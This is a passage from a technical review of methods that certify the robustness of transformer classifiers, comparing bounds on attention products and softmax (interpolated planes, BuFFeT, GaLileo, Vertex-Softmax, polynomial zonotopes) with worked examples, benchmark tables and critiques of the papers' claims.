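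Huang and colleagues also argue that the mean gap is the wrong target. They say a proof succeeds or fails according to the gap at the input where the true margin is smallest. That gap is a better target than the mean, but the middle row of the table is a counterexample to their claim. The true minimum of $qk - 2t$ is at $t = 0$, where all three planes are exactly 1 below the surface, yet one gives a bound of $-1$ and the others $-3$. A linear bound can reach its minimum at a different input from the true margin, so a small gap at the true minimum is necessary for a good bound but not sufficient.

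### Planes with an adjustable slope

Since the best slope depends on the rest of the network, two groups have made it adjustable. Their methods are easiest to compare after rescaling both variables to lie between $-1$ and 1:

$$\tilde x = \frac{x - c_x}{r_x}, \qquad \tilde y = \frac{y - c_y}{r_y}, \qquad xy = c_x c_y + c_y(x - c_x) + c_x(y - c_y) + r_x r_y\, \tilde x \tilde y.$$

Every term except the last is linear, so the verifier only has to bound $\tilde x \tilde y$. The plane $L_1$ becomes $\tilde x \tilde y \ge -(\tilde x + \tilde y) - 1$, and $L_2$ becomes $\tilde x \tilde y \ge (\tilde x + \tilde y) - 1$.

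**Interpolation.** Like PROVER, Huang and colleagues use weighted averages of valid planes. Averaging keeps the mean gap at $r_x r_y$, and the lower planes form the family

$$\tilde x \tilde y \ge \alpha(\tilde x + \tilde y) - 1, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives $L_1$, $\alpha = 1$ gives $L_2$, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the plane halfway between them. The upper planes form a similar family with a separate parameter.

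**Tangents.** Their other method starts from a curved lower bound,

$$\tilde x \tilde y \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde x + \tilde y)^2 - 1,$$

which holds because the right-hand side equals $\tilde x \tilde y$ minus $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde x^2 + \tilde y^2)$, and that quantity is never negative here. Huang and colleagues prove that this surface has the smallest mean gap of any convex quadratic lower bound, at two thirds of $r_x r_y$. Because it is convex, every tangent plane lies below it and is therefore a valid lower bound on the product as well. The tangent at a point where $\tilde x + \tilde y = \alpha$ is

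$$\tilde x \tilde y \ge \alpha(\tilde x + \tilde y) - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2.$$

This is the interpolated plane with the same slopes, lowered by $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2$. The curved bound is tighter than any plane, but the advantage disappears once the verifier replaces it with a tangent. Tangent points with $\tilde x + \tilde y$ beyond $\pm 1$ give steeper planes, but these lie on or below $L_1$ or $L_2$ throughout the rectangle, so no tangent improves on interpolation.

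A smaller mean gap does not always give a better certificate. In the worked example, the tangent with $\alpha = 0.4$ has a mean gap of 1.08, slightly more than the 1.0 of $L_1$, but it gives a lower bound of $-1.88$ for $qk - 2t$, while $L_1$ gives $-3$. The tangent's bound is tighter because its slope suits the problem better.

**A ReLU in disguise.** Liu, Zhang and Zhao reached the interpolated planes by another route in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). They start from the observation that the higher of the two lower planes is a better bound than either alone. It isn't a plane, however, and tracking both pieces for every product would create exponentially many cases. Their method, BuFFeT, rewrites the maximum as

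$$\max(L_1, L_2) = L_1 + \max(0,\, L_2 - L_1).$$

The second term is a ReLU, so the verifier can replace it with the usual lower line, whose slope $w$ lies between 0 and 1. This gives

$$L_1 + w(L_2 - L_1) = (1 - w)L_1 + w L_2,$$

which is the interpolated plane with $\alpha = 2w - 1$. As $w$ runs from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ runs from $-1$ to 1, so the two methods search exactly the same planes. The upper planes work in the same way, with a minimum in place of the maximum. What the ReLU form adds is access to existing techniques for choosing ReLU slopes.

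Liu and colleagues try two such techniques. The optimised version, o-BuFFeT, chooses $w$ by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, picks $w = 0$ or $w = 1$ by comparing the two ends of the ReLU's input range, much as Shi and colleagues do for ordinary ReLUs.

In the rule-based version, the ReLU's input is $2 r_x r_y (\tilde x + \tilde y)$, which ranges from $-4 r_x r_y$ to $4 r_x r_y$ over the rectangle. Because this range is symmetric about zero, the rule always produces a tie, equivalent to the tie between mean gaps. Yet r-BuFFeT's results differ from those of CROWN-BaF, possibly because the program computes an asymmetric range, for example by tracing it back to the input, or because it breaks ties in favour of $L_2$.

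When the margin is linear except for a single product, interpolating between $L_1$ and $L_2$ gives the tightest bound that planes over the rectangle can give. The diagonal where $L_1$ and $L_2$ meet splits the rectangle into two triangles. On each triangle, the higher plane touches the surface at all three corners, so no valid plane can rise above it anywhere in that triangle. By a standard minimax theorem, some weighted average of $L_1$ and $L_2$ gives the same bound as their maximum.

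A real network has many products, and the plane chosen for one affects the ranges of later ones. This makes the joint problem non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. Even the best plane depends only on the rectangle. In the example, $q$ and $k$ move together along a line inside it, so the precise zonotope gives the exact bound for $qk - 2t$ but no plane over the whole rectangle does. If the range of $t$ is split at 0, suitable planes on the two smaller rectangles also give a lower bound of 0.

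### What adjustable slopes gain in practice

Huang and colleagues tested their two methods on sentiment classifiers like those of Shi and colleagues, with one to three attention layers, four heads and hidden sizes of 256 and 512. The classifiers learned from SST or from Yelp, a set of customer reviews. Each instance is a sentence with one position whose embedding may move, and there were 60 instances for Yelp and 50 for SST. The average certified radii for a Euclidean ball were:

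| Model | Original planes | Tangents | Interpolation | Gain from interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 5% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 9% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2% |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3% |

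Interpolation has the largest average in every row, and also for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, where the gains are between 0.3% and 10%. Tangents do about 8% worse than the original planes on the one-layer SST model. They cannot reproduce the original planes, because the tangent with the same slopes as $L_1$ lies $\tfrac{1}{2} r_x r_y$ below $L_1$.

The original planes still give the largest radius on some instances, including 22 of the 50 for the one-layer SST model with the $\ell_1$ norm, compared with 21 for interpolation. Interpolation includes the original planes as a special case, so its radius should never be smaller, and Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller radii to the non-convex search. The search probably also explains why tangents sometimes give a larger radius than interpolation. The tangent search starts from the halfway planes, while the interpolation search starts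 close to $\alpha = -1$. The sigmoid that Huang and colleagues use to keep each parameter in range is about 14 times flatter there than in the middle, so the first steps are small.

In their introduction, Huang and colleagues claim that their approach verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. Their results support a weaker claim that they make later in the paper, that their methods do better than the original planes in more than 85% of cases. The wins in their table add up to 849 of 990 cases, or 86%, where a win means that one of the two new methods has the largest radius. This total is slightly off because one row lists 54 wins for 50 instances. A win can also be tiny, and most of the average gains are below 10%.

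The new methods are more precise but slower. At a fixed radius on a three-layer network, they take up to 100 seconds per instance, while the original planes take up to 21 seconds. Finding a certified radius requires about 15 such queries, so it could take 25 minutes with the new methods.

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on deeper models. They trained classifiers with one, two, three and six layers, eight heads and a hidden size of 512, and also used TinyBERT, a compact relative of the language model BERT with four layers and twelve heads. In 2020, Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to verify tightly. TinyBERT is also pre-trained, but much smaller. On each of the ten models, Liu and colleagues ran 140 tasks in which a single word's embedding moves within an $\ell_1$ ball, and they compared the certified radii with those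 of CROWN-BaF.

The radii hardly differ with one layer, but with six layers r-BuFFeT certifies radii up to 1.8 times as large as CROWN-BaF's, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT the largest gain is about 2.7 times for both SST and Yelp. These are the best results among the tasks, so the typical gain is smaller, and they aren't directly comparable to the averages of Huang and colleagues. Both groups find larger gains in deeper networks, where a tighter product in one layer also narrows the rectangles in the next.

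CROWN-BaF also beats r-BuFFeT in a few tasks on the six-layer Yelp model and on both TinyBERT models. It beats o-BuFFeT in only one of 1,400 tasks, on a three-layer Yelp model.

Average times in seconds per task, on two graphics processors, were:

| Model | CROWN-BaF | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
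| SST, TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.1 | 9.4 | 673 |
| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.3 | 3.3 | 175 |

The rule adds almost no running time, while optimisation multiplies the time by 34 to 97. Each optimisation step takes about as long as one run of CROWN-BaF, and o-BuFFeT may need hundreds of steps. In one Yelp task that Liu and colleagues followed step by step, o-BuFFeT started from random slopes, proved the property after about 100 steps, and needed about 600 to match the margin that CROWN-BaF gets without any search. In another, CROWN-BaF failed and o-BuFFeT succeeded after about 800 steps. Starting from CROWN-BaF's slopes should save much of this time, and Liu and colleagues list it as future work.

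Products are only one source of looseness in attention. In a smaller experiment on the three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and measured how much each refinement raised the lower bound on the margin. Optimising the product planes raised it by 0.5% on average, a tighter softmax bound by 1.2%, and the two together by 1.6%. *GaLileo*, a verifier with new linear bounds for softmax, certifies radii up to 3.24 times as large as CROWN-BaF's in similar running time.

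## Bounding softmax, and using the fact that attention weights sum to one

Softmax comes between the two products of an attention layer. It computes each weight $a_i$ by dividing $e^{s_i}$ by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in the row. The verifier already has a range for each score and must now bound the weighted sum of the values.

Three scores are enough to compare the methods. Suppose each score can lie anywhere in $[-1, 1]$ and the values are 0, 1 and 2, so the output is $o = a_2 + 2a_3$. Its true minimum is 0.320.

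### Four steps for each weight

Shi and colleagues split softmax into four operations. They bound each exponential by a chord above and a tangent below, then add these bounds to bound the sum. They bound the reciprocal of the sum with another chord and tangent, and use the product planes to bound the reciprocal times $e^{s_i}$.

In the example, $e^{s_i}$ lies between 0.37 and 2.72, the sum between 1.10 and 8.15, and the reciprocal between 0.12 and 0.91. Multiplying the ranges gives a weight between 0.045 and 2.46, although no weight can exceed 1. Linear bounds only lower the upper limit to about 2.4. The limit is too high because $e^{s_i}$ appears in both the numerator and the sum, and a weight of 2.46 would need $s_i$ to be 1 in the numerator and $-1$ in the sum.

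The four steps also ignore that the weights in a row sum to one. Suppose the verifier had the exact range of each weight, about $[0.063, 0.787]$. If it treated the three weights as independent, it would set them all to 0.063 and get a lower bound of 0.190 on the output, even though those weights sum to 0.19 instead of one. The error grows when the values are far from zero. Adding 10 to every value raises the true minimum from 0.32 to 10.32 but raises the independent bound from 0.19 to only 2.09.

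CROWN-BaF's linear bounds do somewhat better than independent ranges because they express all the attention weights in terms of the same inputs, but they don't force the weights to sum to one.

### DeepT's score differences and sum constraint

DeepT starts from a different form of softmax. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_i}$ gives

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{s_j - s_i}}.$$

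This form needs no multiplication, and each exponential appears only once. In the example, the differences lie in $[-2, 2]$, so the denominator lies between 1.27 and 15.8, which gives the exact range $[0.063, 0.787]$.

Zonotopes also handle score differences well, because subtracting one zonotope expression from another is exact. If a change to the input raises all three scores equally, the shared noise symbols cancel, so every difference stays at zero and every weight stays at exactly one third. A verifier that stores only the three score ranges cannot derive this.

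DeepT still has to enclose the exponentials and the reciprocal between straight lines, and the error from one step widens the range at the next. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a linear bound that combines the best choices of Shi and colleagues and of DeepT. In the example, the planes of this bound range from 0 to 1 over the score box, so on their own they only limit the weight to between 0 and 1, which is already true by definition.

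DeepT then adds the sum constraint explicitly. In a zonotope, the requirement that the weights sum to one becomes a linear equation between noise symbols. Take a row with two weights,

$$a_1 = 0.6 + 0.2\eta_1 + 0.1\eta_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.4 - 0.2\eta_1 + 0.05\eta_3,$$

where $\eta_2$ and $\eta_3$ cover the relaxation errors. The sum is 1 only if $0.1\eta_2 + 0.05\eta_3 = 0$, so $\eta_2 = -0.5\eta_3$. This halves the range of $\eta_2$ and lowers the largest possible $a_1$ from 0.9 to 0.85. Substituting for $\eta_2$ also makes the two errors cancel. If both values are 5, the output is now exactly 5, while without the constraint it could be anywhere from 4.25 to 5.75.

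For the three-score example, combining the sum constraint with the exact range of each weight raises the lower bound from 0.190 to 0.276. This removes most of the looseness, but some remains because the minimum is at weights of 0.787, 0.150 and 0.063, which no scores in the box produce. Two scores in $[-1, 1]$ differ by at most 2, so one weight can be at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times another, but here the largest is 12.4 times the smallest.

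### Curved bounds from Wei and colleagues

Using linear bounds at every step loses precision that curved bounds would keep. Wei and colleagues therefore derive curved bounds for the whole softmax function and convert them to linear ones only at the end, if at all. Their lower bounds are convex and their upper bounds concave, so a convex optimisation solver can use them directly.

Write $d_j = s_j - s_i$ and $S = \sum_j e^{d_j}$, so that $a_i = 1/S$, and let $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ be the smallest and largest values of the weight. The exponential-reciprocal (ER) bounds are

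$$\frac{1}{S_{\text{chord}}} \;\le\; a_i \;\le\; \overline{p} + \underline{p} - \overline{p}\,\underline{p}\,S,$$

where $S_{\text{chord}}$ replaces each exponential in $S$ by its chord. The upper bound is the chord of the function $1/S$, with the exact $S$ left inside.

The second pair of bounds uses $a_i = e^{-\log S}$, and Wei and colleagues call it LSE, for "log-sum-exp". Since $-\log S$ is a concave function of the scores, replacing the outer exponential by its chord gives a concave upper bound. The lower bound is

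$$a_i \;\ge\; \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j \text{chord}_j(s_j)},$$

where $\text{chord}_j$ is the chord of $e^{s_j}$ over the range of that score. These ranges are half as wide as the ranges of the differences in the example, so the chords fit better.

At the centre of the score box, where all three scores are 0 and the true weight is 0.333, the bounds compare as follows:

| Method | Lower bound at the centre | Upper bound at the centre |
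|---|---|---|
| Straight lines at each step | 0.117 | 0.907 |
| ER | 0.117 | 0.701 |
| LSE | 0.216 | 0.540 |

Wei and colleagues prove that the ER bounds are always at least as tight as the straight-line bounds, and that the LSE upper bound is always at least as tight as the ER one. For lower bounds, they prove that LSE is consistently tighter than ER only when there are two scores. With more scores, either can be tighter. In tests on random score ranges, switching from ER to LSE roughly halved the average gap of the upper bound. The straight-line upper bound was especially loose on weights that tend to be small, with an average gap at least ten times that of the constant $\overline{p}$, which does not depend on the scores.

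A CROWN-style verifier needs linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues replace each curve with its tangent plane at the centre of the score box. They also test a variant, LSE*, that measures every score relative to the one with the highest midpoint. This helps when one weight is much larger than the rest.

They trained three attention networks of different sizes on handwritten digits, using adversarial training, and tried to certify the first 500 test images with every pixel free to move by up to $\epsilon$. They also trained a transformer on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, and perturbed the embeddings of the whole sentence. The percentages certified were:

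| Network | $\epsilon$ | Straight lines | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 5/256 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| Digits, medium | 5/256 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Digits, large | 5/256 | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| SST-2 | 0.10 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| SST-2 | 0.16 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

The four verifiers differ only in their softmax bounds, so the gains on digits must come from those bounds. The certified share more than doubles for the medium network. On text, the best new bound gains at most 2.2 percentage points. Wei and colleagues do not explain why the gains are smaller on text. One possible reason is that the text model has narrower score ranges, since all of these bounds are nearly the same on narrow ranges.

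Wei and colleagues also used the curves without tangents for the softmax at the output of a classifier. They bounded how badly a five-model ensemble for classifying digits could estimate its own uncertainty when each pixel changes by up to 3/256. The upper bound on the average log-likelihood loss fell from 0.442 with straight lines to 0.420 with LSE*. The time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds, although they used a general-purpose solver and did not try to make it fast.

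A convex solver can also take the sum constraint as one more linear condition. CROWN stores only one lower and one upper plane for each attention weight, so it cannot represent a condition on several weights.

### GaLileo and a problem with its bounds

*GaLileo* bounds softmax directly as a function of $n$ scores, without the decomposition. It relies on softmax being monotone in each score, as a weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. The weight is therefore smallest at the corner of the score box where its own score is lowest and the others are highest, and largest at the opposite corner.

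The lower plane starts from the true weight at the minimum corner. Its slope for each score is the smaller of the derivative at that corner and the average slope along the edge leading away from it. The same rule gives the upper plane, starting from the maximum corner. Each slope needs only one edge, so the computation grows linearly with the number of scores. In the three-score example, the lower and upper planes have heights of 0.166 and 0.452 at the centre, where the upper plane is tighter than the LSE bound and the lower plane is looser.

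Both planes are valid in that example, but the formula is not sound in general. Take two scores, $s_1$ in $[0, 1]$ and $s_2$ in $[-1, 0]$, and the weight $a_1 = 1/(1 + e^{s_2 - s_1})$. At the minimum corner, both scores are 0 and the weight is 0.5. The derivative there is 0.25, and the average slope along either edge is 0.231, so the formula uses 0.231 for both scores. At $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, the lower plane reaches

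$$0.5 + 0.231 + 0.231 = 0.962,$$

but the true weight is 0.881.

The formula fails because it measures each slope while the other score is still at its corner value. When both scores move, the weight gets closer to 1 and its curve flattens, so the weight rises by less than the sum of the two separate rises. *GaLileo* includes a proof of a more general theorem, which uses the smallest derivative along each edge. That version fails at the same point, where it gives a lower bound of 0.893. The mistake is in a lemma that treats the change along one coordinate as the function's entire change from the corner.

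The size of the violation depends on the width of the ranges. If both scores have ranges of width 0.1 instead of 1, the lower plane is too high by only about 0.0001. The code may also differ from the printed formula, but Rezazadeh and Davoodi report that the code is not publicly available. Until someone checks or repairs the bounds, GaLileo's certified radii are best read as estimates.

The experiments used sentiment classifiers with four heads, 3 to 12 layers and hidden sizes from 128 to 512. For each model, the tests took 10 correctly classified sentences of fewer than 32 words and computed a radius for each word separately. With a hidden size of 256 and a Euclidean ball, the average radii were:

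| Dataset and layers | CROWN-BaF | *GaLileo* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 | 0.272 | 0.279 | 1.03 |
| SST, 6 | 0.070 | 0.086 | 1.23 |
| SST, 12 | 0.0042 | 0.0049 | 1.17 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.125 | 0.148 | 1.18 |
| Yelp, 6 | 0.0054 | 0.012 | 2.22 |

Both methods took about the same time, roughly 6 seconds per word with three layers and just under a minute with 12. The claimed maximum gain of 3.24 times does not appear in any of the paper's tables. The largest ratio to CROWN-BaF in the tables is 2.91, for a six-layer Yelp model, and most ratios are between 1.0 and 1.7.

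A zonotope requires the upper and lower planes to be parallel, so it cannot use the original pair unchanged. A zonotope version did better than DeepT on Yelp models with three layers, by about 10%, and with 12 layers, by a factor of 2.3 to 3.1. With six layers, it was 2% better for the $\ell_1$ norm but 11% and 18% worse for the other two norms. It took about half as long as DeepT in all of these tests.

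*GaLileo* also covers perturbations of several words at once, using the words with the smallest individual radii in each sentence. On a three-layer SST model, the average Euclidean radius fell from 0.149 for two words to 0.073 for three and 0.047 for five.

### Solving the weighted sum exactly

All the methods so far bound the weights first and combine them with the values afterwards. Rezazadeh and Davoodi do both at once. Their algorithm, Vertex-Softmax, takes a range $[l_j, u_j]$ for each score and a fixed coefficient $c_j$ for each weight, and computes

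$$\min_{l \le s \le u} \; \sum_j c_j a_j$$

exactly. In the three-score example, the coefficients are the values 0, 1 and 2. There is no need to add the sum constraint, because the algorithm never separates the weights from the scores that produce them.

Let $y_j = e^{s_j}$, which ranges from $L_j = e^{l_j}$ to $U_j = e^{u_j}$. The quantity to minimise is then a weighted average of the coefficients:

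$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

If all the $y_j$ except $y_i$ stay fixed, with $A = \sum_{j \ne i} c_j y_j$ and $D = \sum_{j \ne i} y_j$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial y_i} = \frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2}.$$

The numerator does not contain $y_i$, so the derivative never changes sign as $y_i$ varies, and one end of the range of $y_i$ minimizes the expression when the other scores are fixed. Moving the scores to their best ends one at a time therefore never increases the value, so some corner of the box attains the minimum.

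A row of $K$ scores has $2^K$ corners, which is too many to check for long rows. The threshold theorem cuts the number to $K + 1$. Let $\rho$ be the minimum value of $R$. Because $R(y) \ge \rho$ everywhere in the box,

$$\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\, y_j \ge 0,$$

with equality at the minimum. The $y_j$ at the minimum must therefore make this sum as small as possible, and each term can be minimised separately. If $c_j < \rho$, the term is smallest when $y_j = U_j$. If $c_j > \rho$, it is smallest when $y_j = L_j$. If $c_j = \rho$, the choice makes no difference. In other words, the worst case gives as much weight as possible to coefficients below the resulting average and as little as possible to those above it.

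The algorithm doesn't know $\rho$ in advance, but it only needs to try every possible cut-off:

1. Sort the coefficients from smallest to largest.
2. For each $m$ from 0 to $K$, put the $m$ scores with the smallest coefficients at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits.
3. Compute $R$ for each choice and return the smallest result.

Running totals make each new value of $R$ cheap to compute, so sorting takes most of the time and the total cost is of order $K \log K$. For the three-score example, the four candidates are:

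| $m$ | Scores | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −1, −1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.000 |

The smallest is 0.320, compared with 0.276 for the sum constraint and 0.190 for independent weights. It also satisfies the theorem's condition, since the only coefficient below 0.320 is the one for the score at its upper limit.

In a network, the coefficients come from the values and from the layers after attention, and they are usually uncertain. Rezazadeh and Davoodi replace each one by its lower bound, which is sound because attention weights are never negative. For rows of up to 16 scores, their fast algorithm agreed with a search over all corners to within $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Their large experiments use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but they also give a version that rounds outwards.

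### What separate score ranges leave out

Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a higher lower bound than Vertex-Softmax from the same coefficients and separate score ranges. Some scores within these ranges attain the minimum that Vertex-Softmax returns. A method that uses only these ranges cannot rule those scores out, so it cannot soundly claim a higher bound. The bound may still be loose for the network, because the network may never produce those scores.

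The ranges leave out correlation between the scores, which can make the bound much looser. Suppose the three scores all equal some number $t$ in $[-1, 1]$. Each score still has the range $[-1, 1]$, so Vertex-Softmax returns 0.320, but the weights are always one third and the output is always 1.

Scores can also be correlated with values. Suppose a row has two tokens, the first with score and value 0, and the second with score and value $t$. The output is $t/(1 + e^{-t})$, and its minimum on $[-1, 1]$ is $-0.269$, because the second token's weight is low when its value is low. Bounding the weight and value separately ignores this correlation and combines the lowest value, $-1$, with the highest weight, 0.731, which gives a bound of $-0.731$.

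Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured these losses on very small attention problems, where they could estimate the true minimum by checking a dense grid of inputs. With a single row, the remaining gap was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from the value bounds and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. With two rows and a residual connection, the gap was 0.379, of which 0.151 came from minimising each row separately, which can combine worst cases that no single input produces.

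Their comparison of softmax bounds on random attention problems also suggests that softmax is only part of the difficulty. With rows of four scores and 600 trials, they report:

| Softmax bound | Certified | Average gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| LSE, from Wei and colleagues | 12.8% | 0.525 |
| *GaLileo*, reimplemented | 16.5% | 0.471 |
| Vertex-Softmax | 18.0% | 0.456 |

Replacing LSE with the exact solution closes only 13% of the gap. No softmax bound could close more of it using the same score ranges and coefficients, though some of the remaining gap may come from attacks that miss the worst input.

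A verifier that keeps more information can therefore do better than Vertex-Softmax, even with a looser softmax bound. On an image classifier with a residual connection and several heads, α-CROWN, which keeps linear functions of the input, certified 41.0% of images at $\epsilon = 0.03$, while the verifier built on Vertex-Softmax certified 33.7%. The abstract's claim that the new method consistently matches or outperforms α-CROWN is too strong. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, α-CROWN certified only 6.7% and Vertex-Softmax 16.3%. This reversal is plausible because linear softmax bounds get much looser as the score ranges widen. Vertex-Softmax was also about 50 times faster on this network.

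Since both bounds are sound, a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one. Rezazadeh and Davoodi do this with ordinary CROWN for networks that have further layers after attention. The result is never worse than either bound, but neither method uses the other's information about correlations. Other researchers avoid the problem by replacing softmax with a function that is easier to verify, such as sparsemax, which Liu and colleagues mention in their survey of earlier work.

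### Polynomial zonotopes

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, use polynomial zonotopes to keep correlations through softmax. They mainly study control systems, where a verifier has to track every state that a machine could reach over many time steps. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope can also contain products and powers of its noise symbols, such as $\eta_1 \eta_2$ or $\eta_1^2$. It can therefore keep $t^2$ as another term, which an ordinary zonotope has to enclose in a range. Adding and multiplying polynomial zonotopes is exact but produces more terms.

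Softmax is not a polynomial, so it still needs a relaxation. For three scores, Xie and Alanwar write

$$a_i = \sigma\big(-d_1 - \text{softplus}(d_2 - d_1)\big), \qquad \text{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences between the two other scores and $s_i$. This is the log-sum-exp form again, but now every nonlinear step has only one input. The method replaces softplus and the sigmoid by polynomials and adds a proved limit on the error of each. A row with more scores would need one more softplus for each extra score, so the errors would build up along the row.

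The polynomials are Chebyshev approximations, which fit a function over its whole input range. The more common Taylor approximation matches the function at a single point and can become useless far from it. Xie and Alanwar prove that for the sigmoid on a range centred at zero, raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial eventually makes it worse if the range extends more than about 3.1 on either side. Chebyshev polynomials keep improving as the degree rises, however wide the range.

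They also reject the form of softmax that DeepT uses, arguing that on wide ranges the computed range of the denominator can include zero, which leaves the reciprocal unbounded. A careless approximation of the exponentials can cause this, but it is easy to avoid. The denominator is 1 plus a sum of positive numbers, so a verifier can always use 1 as its lower limit. In the linear bounds that Wei and colleagues describe, the tangents are already chosen so that this limit never falls below 1.

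Their main test of softmax takes three scores centred at 1.5, 0 and $-1$, lets each move by up to $r$, and looks for the largest $r$ at which the first weight provably stays the largest:

| Method | Certified $r$ |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.456 |
| Taylor, degree 1 | 0.576 |
| Chebyshev, degree 1 | 0.614 |
| Taylor, degree 4 | 0.610 |
| Chebyshev, degree 4 | 0.622 |
| Exact | 0.750 |

This test provides little evidence about attention and does not require softmax. The first weight is the largest exactly when the first score is the largest, and the gap between the top two scores is 1.5, so the answer is half of that, 0.75. Plain intervals would give the same answer if the scores were subtracted before softmax. The linear methods in the table are simplified versions of Xie and Alanwar's method, not DeepT or the verifier of Shi and colleagues.

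Another test does depend on the weights themselves. For a trained three-class classifier, Xie and Alanwar computed how far the scores could move while the winning probability provably stayed above 0.5. On average, the Chebyshev version allowed 1.23 times as much movement as the Taylor version. They did not multiply the softmax output by uncertain values or pass it to another attention layer, where the correlations would matter most. Their method also does not enforce the sum constraint, and their plots show parts of the computed set where the weights could sum to one only if at least one were negative.

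DeepT passes zonotopes, which are sets, soundly through softmax, so Xie and Alanwar are wrong to claim in the middle of their paper that softmax has "no sound set-level treatment in the literature". They acknowledge earlier sound treatments with linear relaxations in the abstract, and cite both Shi and colleagues and DeepT in the related-work section. DeepT does not contradict their narrower claim to be the first to carry softmax through as a polynomial with shared symbols and a proved error limit.

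*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) propagates constrained polynomial zonotopes, which can also include equations between their symbols, through complete transformer encoders. It represents the products of queries and keys exactly, but covers the error from softmax and layer normalisation with new independent symbols, which loses the correlations within that error. It then adds constraints at important points to recover some of the lost precision. Its main synthetic model has two layers and 1,218 parameters, and takes four tokens as input.

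## Carrying bounds through a whole transformer

The bounds on products and softmax each cover one operation. To prove anything about the margin, a verifier has to chain them from the perturbed embeddings to the class scores. It can work forwards from the input or backwards from the output, and the direction affects how precise the bounds are and how much computation is needed.

### Forward, backward and the sign rule

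Both directions rely on one substitution rule. Suppose a verifier wants a lower bound on a weighted sum of neurons $h_j$ and already has a lower bound $\underline{h}_j$ and an upper bound $\overline{h}_j$ for each. Then

$$\sum_j \lambda_j h_j + c \;\ge\; \sum_{\lambda_j \ge 0} \lambda_j \underline{h}_j + \sum_{\lambda_j < 0} \lambda_j \overline{h}_j + c.$$

To compute a lower bound on a weighted sum of neurons, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower bound and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper bound, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For an upper bound on the sum, it does the opposite. If the neurons' bounds are plain numbers, this method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) writes as a single line of code. If the bounds are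 linear functions, the result is another linear function, so the verifier can repeat the substitution.

A forward computation goes through the neurons in the order the network computes them and bounds each one by linear functions of the perturbed input. A backward computation starts from one quantity, such as the margin, and rewrites it in terms of each earlier layer in turn until only the input remains.

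A small network shows why the direction matters. Let $-2 \le x \le 2$ and

$$h = \max(0, x), \qquad y_1 = h + 1, \qquad y_2 = h, \qquad m = y_1 - y_2.$$

The margin $m = y_1 - y_2$ is always 1. The linear bounds on the ReLU's output are $x \le h \le 0.5x + 1$. Going forwards, the verifier records $y_1 \ge x + 1$ and $y_2 \le 0.5x + 1$, so it gets $m \ge 0.5x$, which is $-1$ at worst. Going backwards, it gets $m = (h + 1) - h = 1$, because the $h$ terms cancel before it has to relax the ReLU.

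Shi and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the gap $D$ between the slopes of a neuron's upper and lower bounds. In a forward computation, an affine map with weights $W$ multiplies this gap by $|W|$, whose entries are all non-negative, so errors can only add up. In a backward computation the multiplier is $W$ itself, and positive and negative entries can cancel. Their printed formula for the forward case is missing a term, however. The gap starts at zero, and as written it would stay at zero in every layer. For an activation between two lines with non-negative slopes $\alpha^L$ and $\alpha^U$, the formula should be

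$$D_{\text{new}} = \alpha^U |W| D_{\text{old}} + (\alpha^U - \alpha^L)\,\Omega,$$

where $\Omega$ is the slope of the lower bound on the activation's input. The corrected version still contains $|W|$, so their argument holds.

The backward direction takes more computation than the forward one. The verifier needs a numerical range for the inputs to a ReLU or a product before it can relax that operation. A forward computation produces these ranges as it goes, but a backward verifier has to run a backward computation from every hidden neuron that enters a nonlinear step, as well as from the margin.

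### CROWN-BaF step by step

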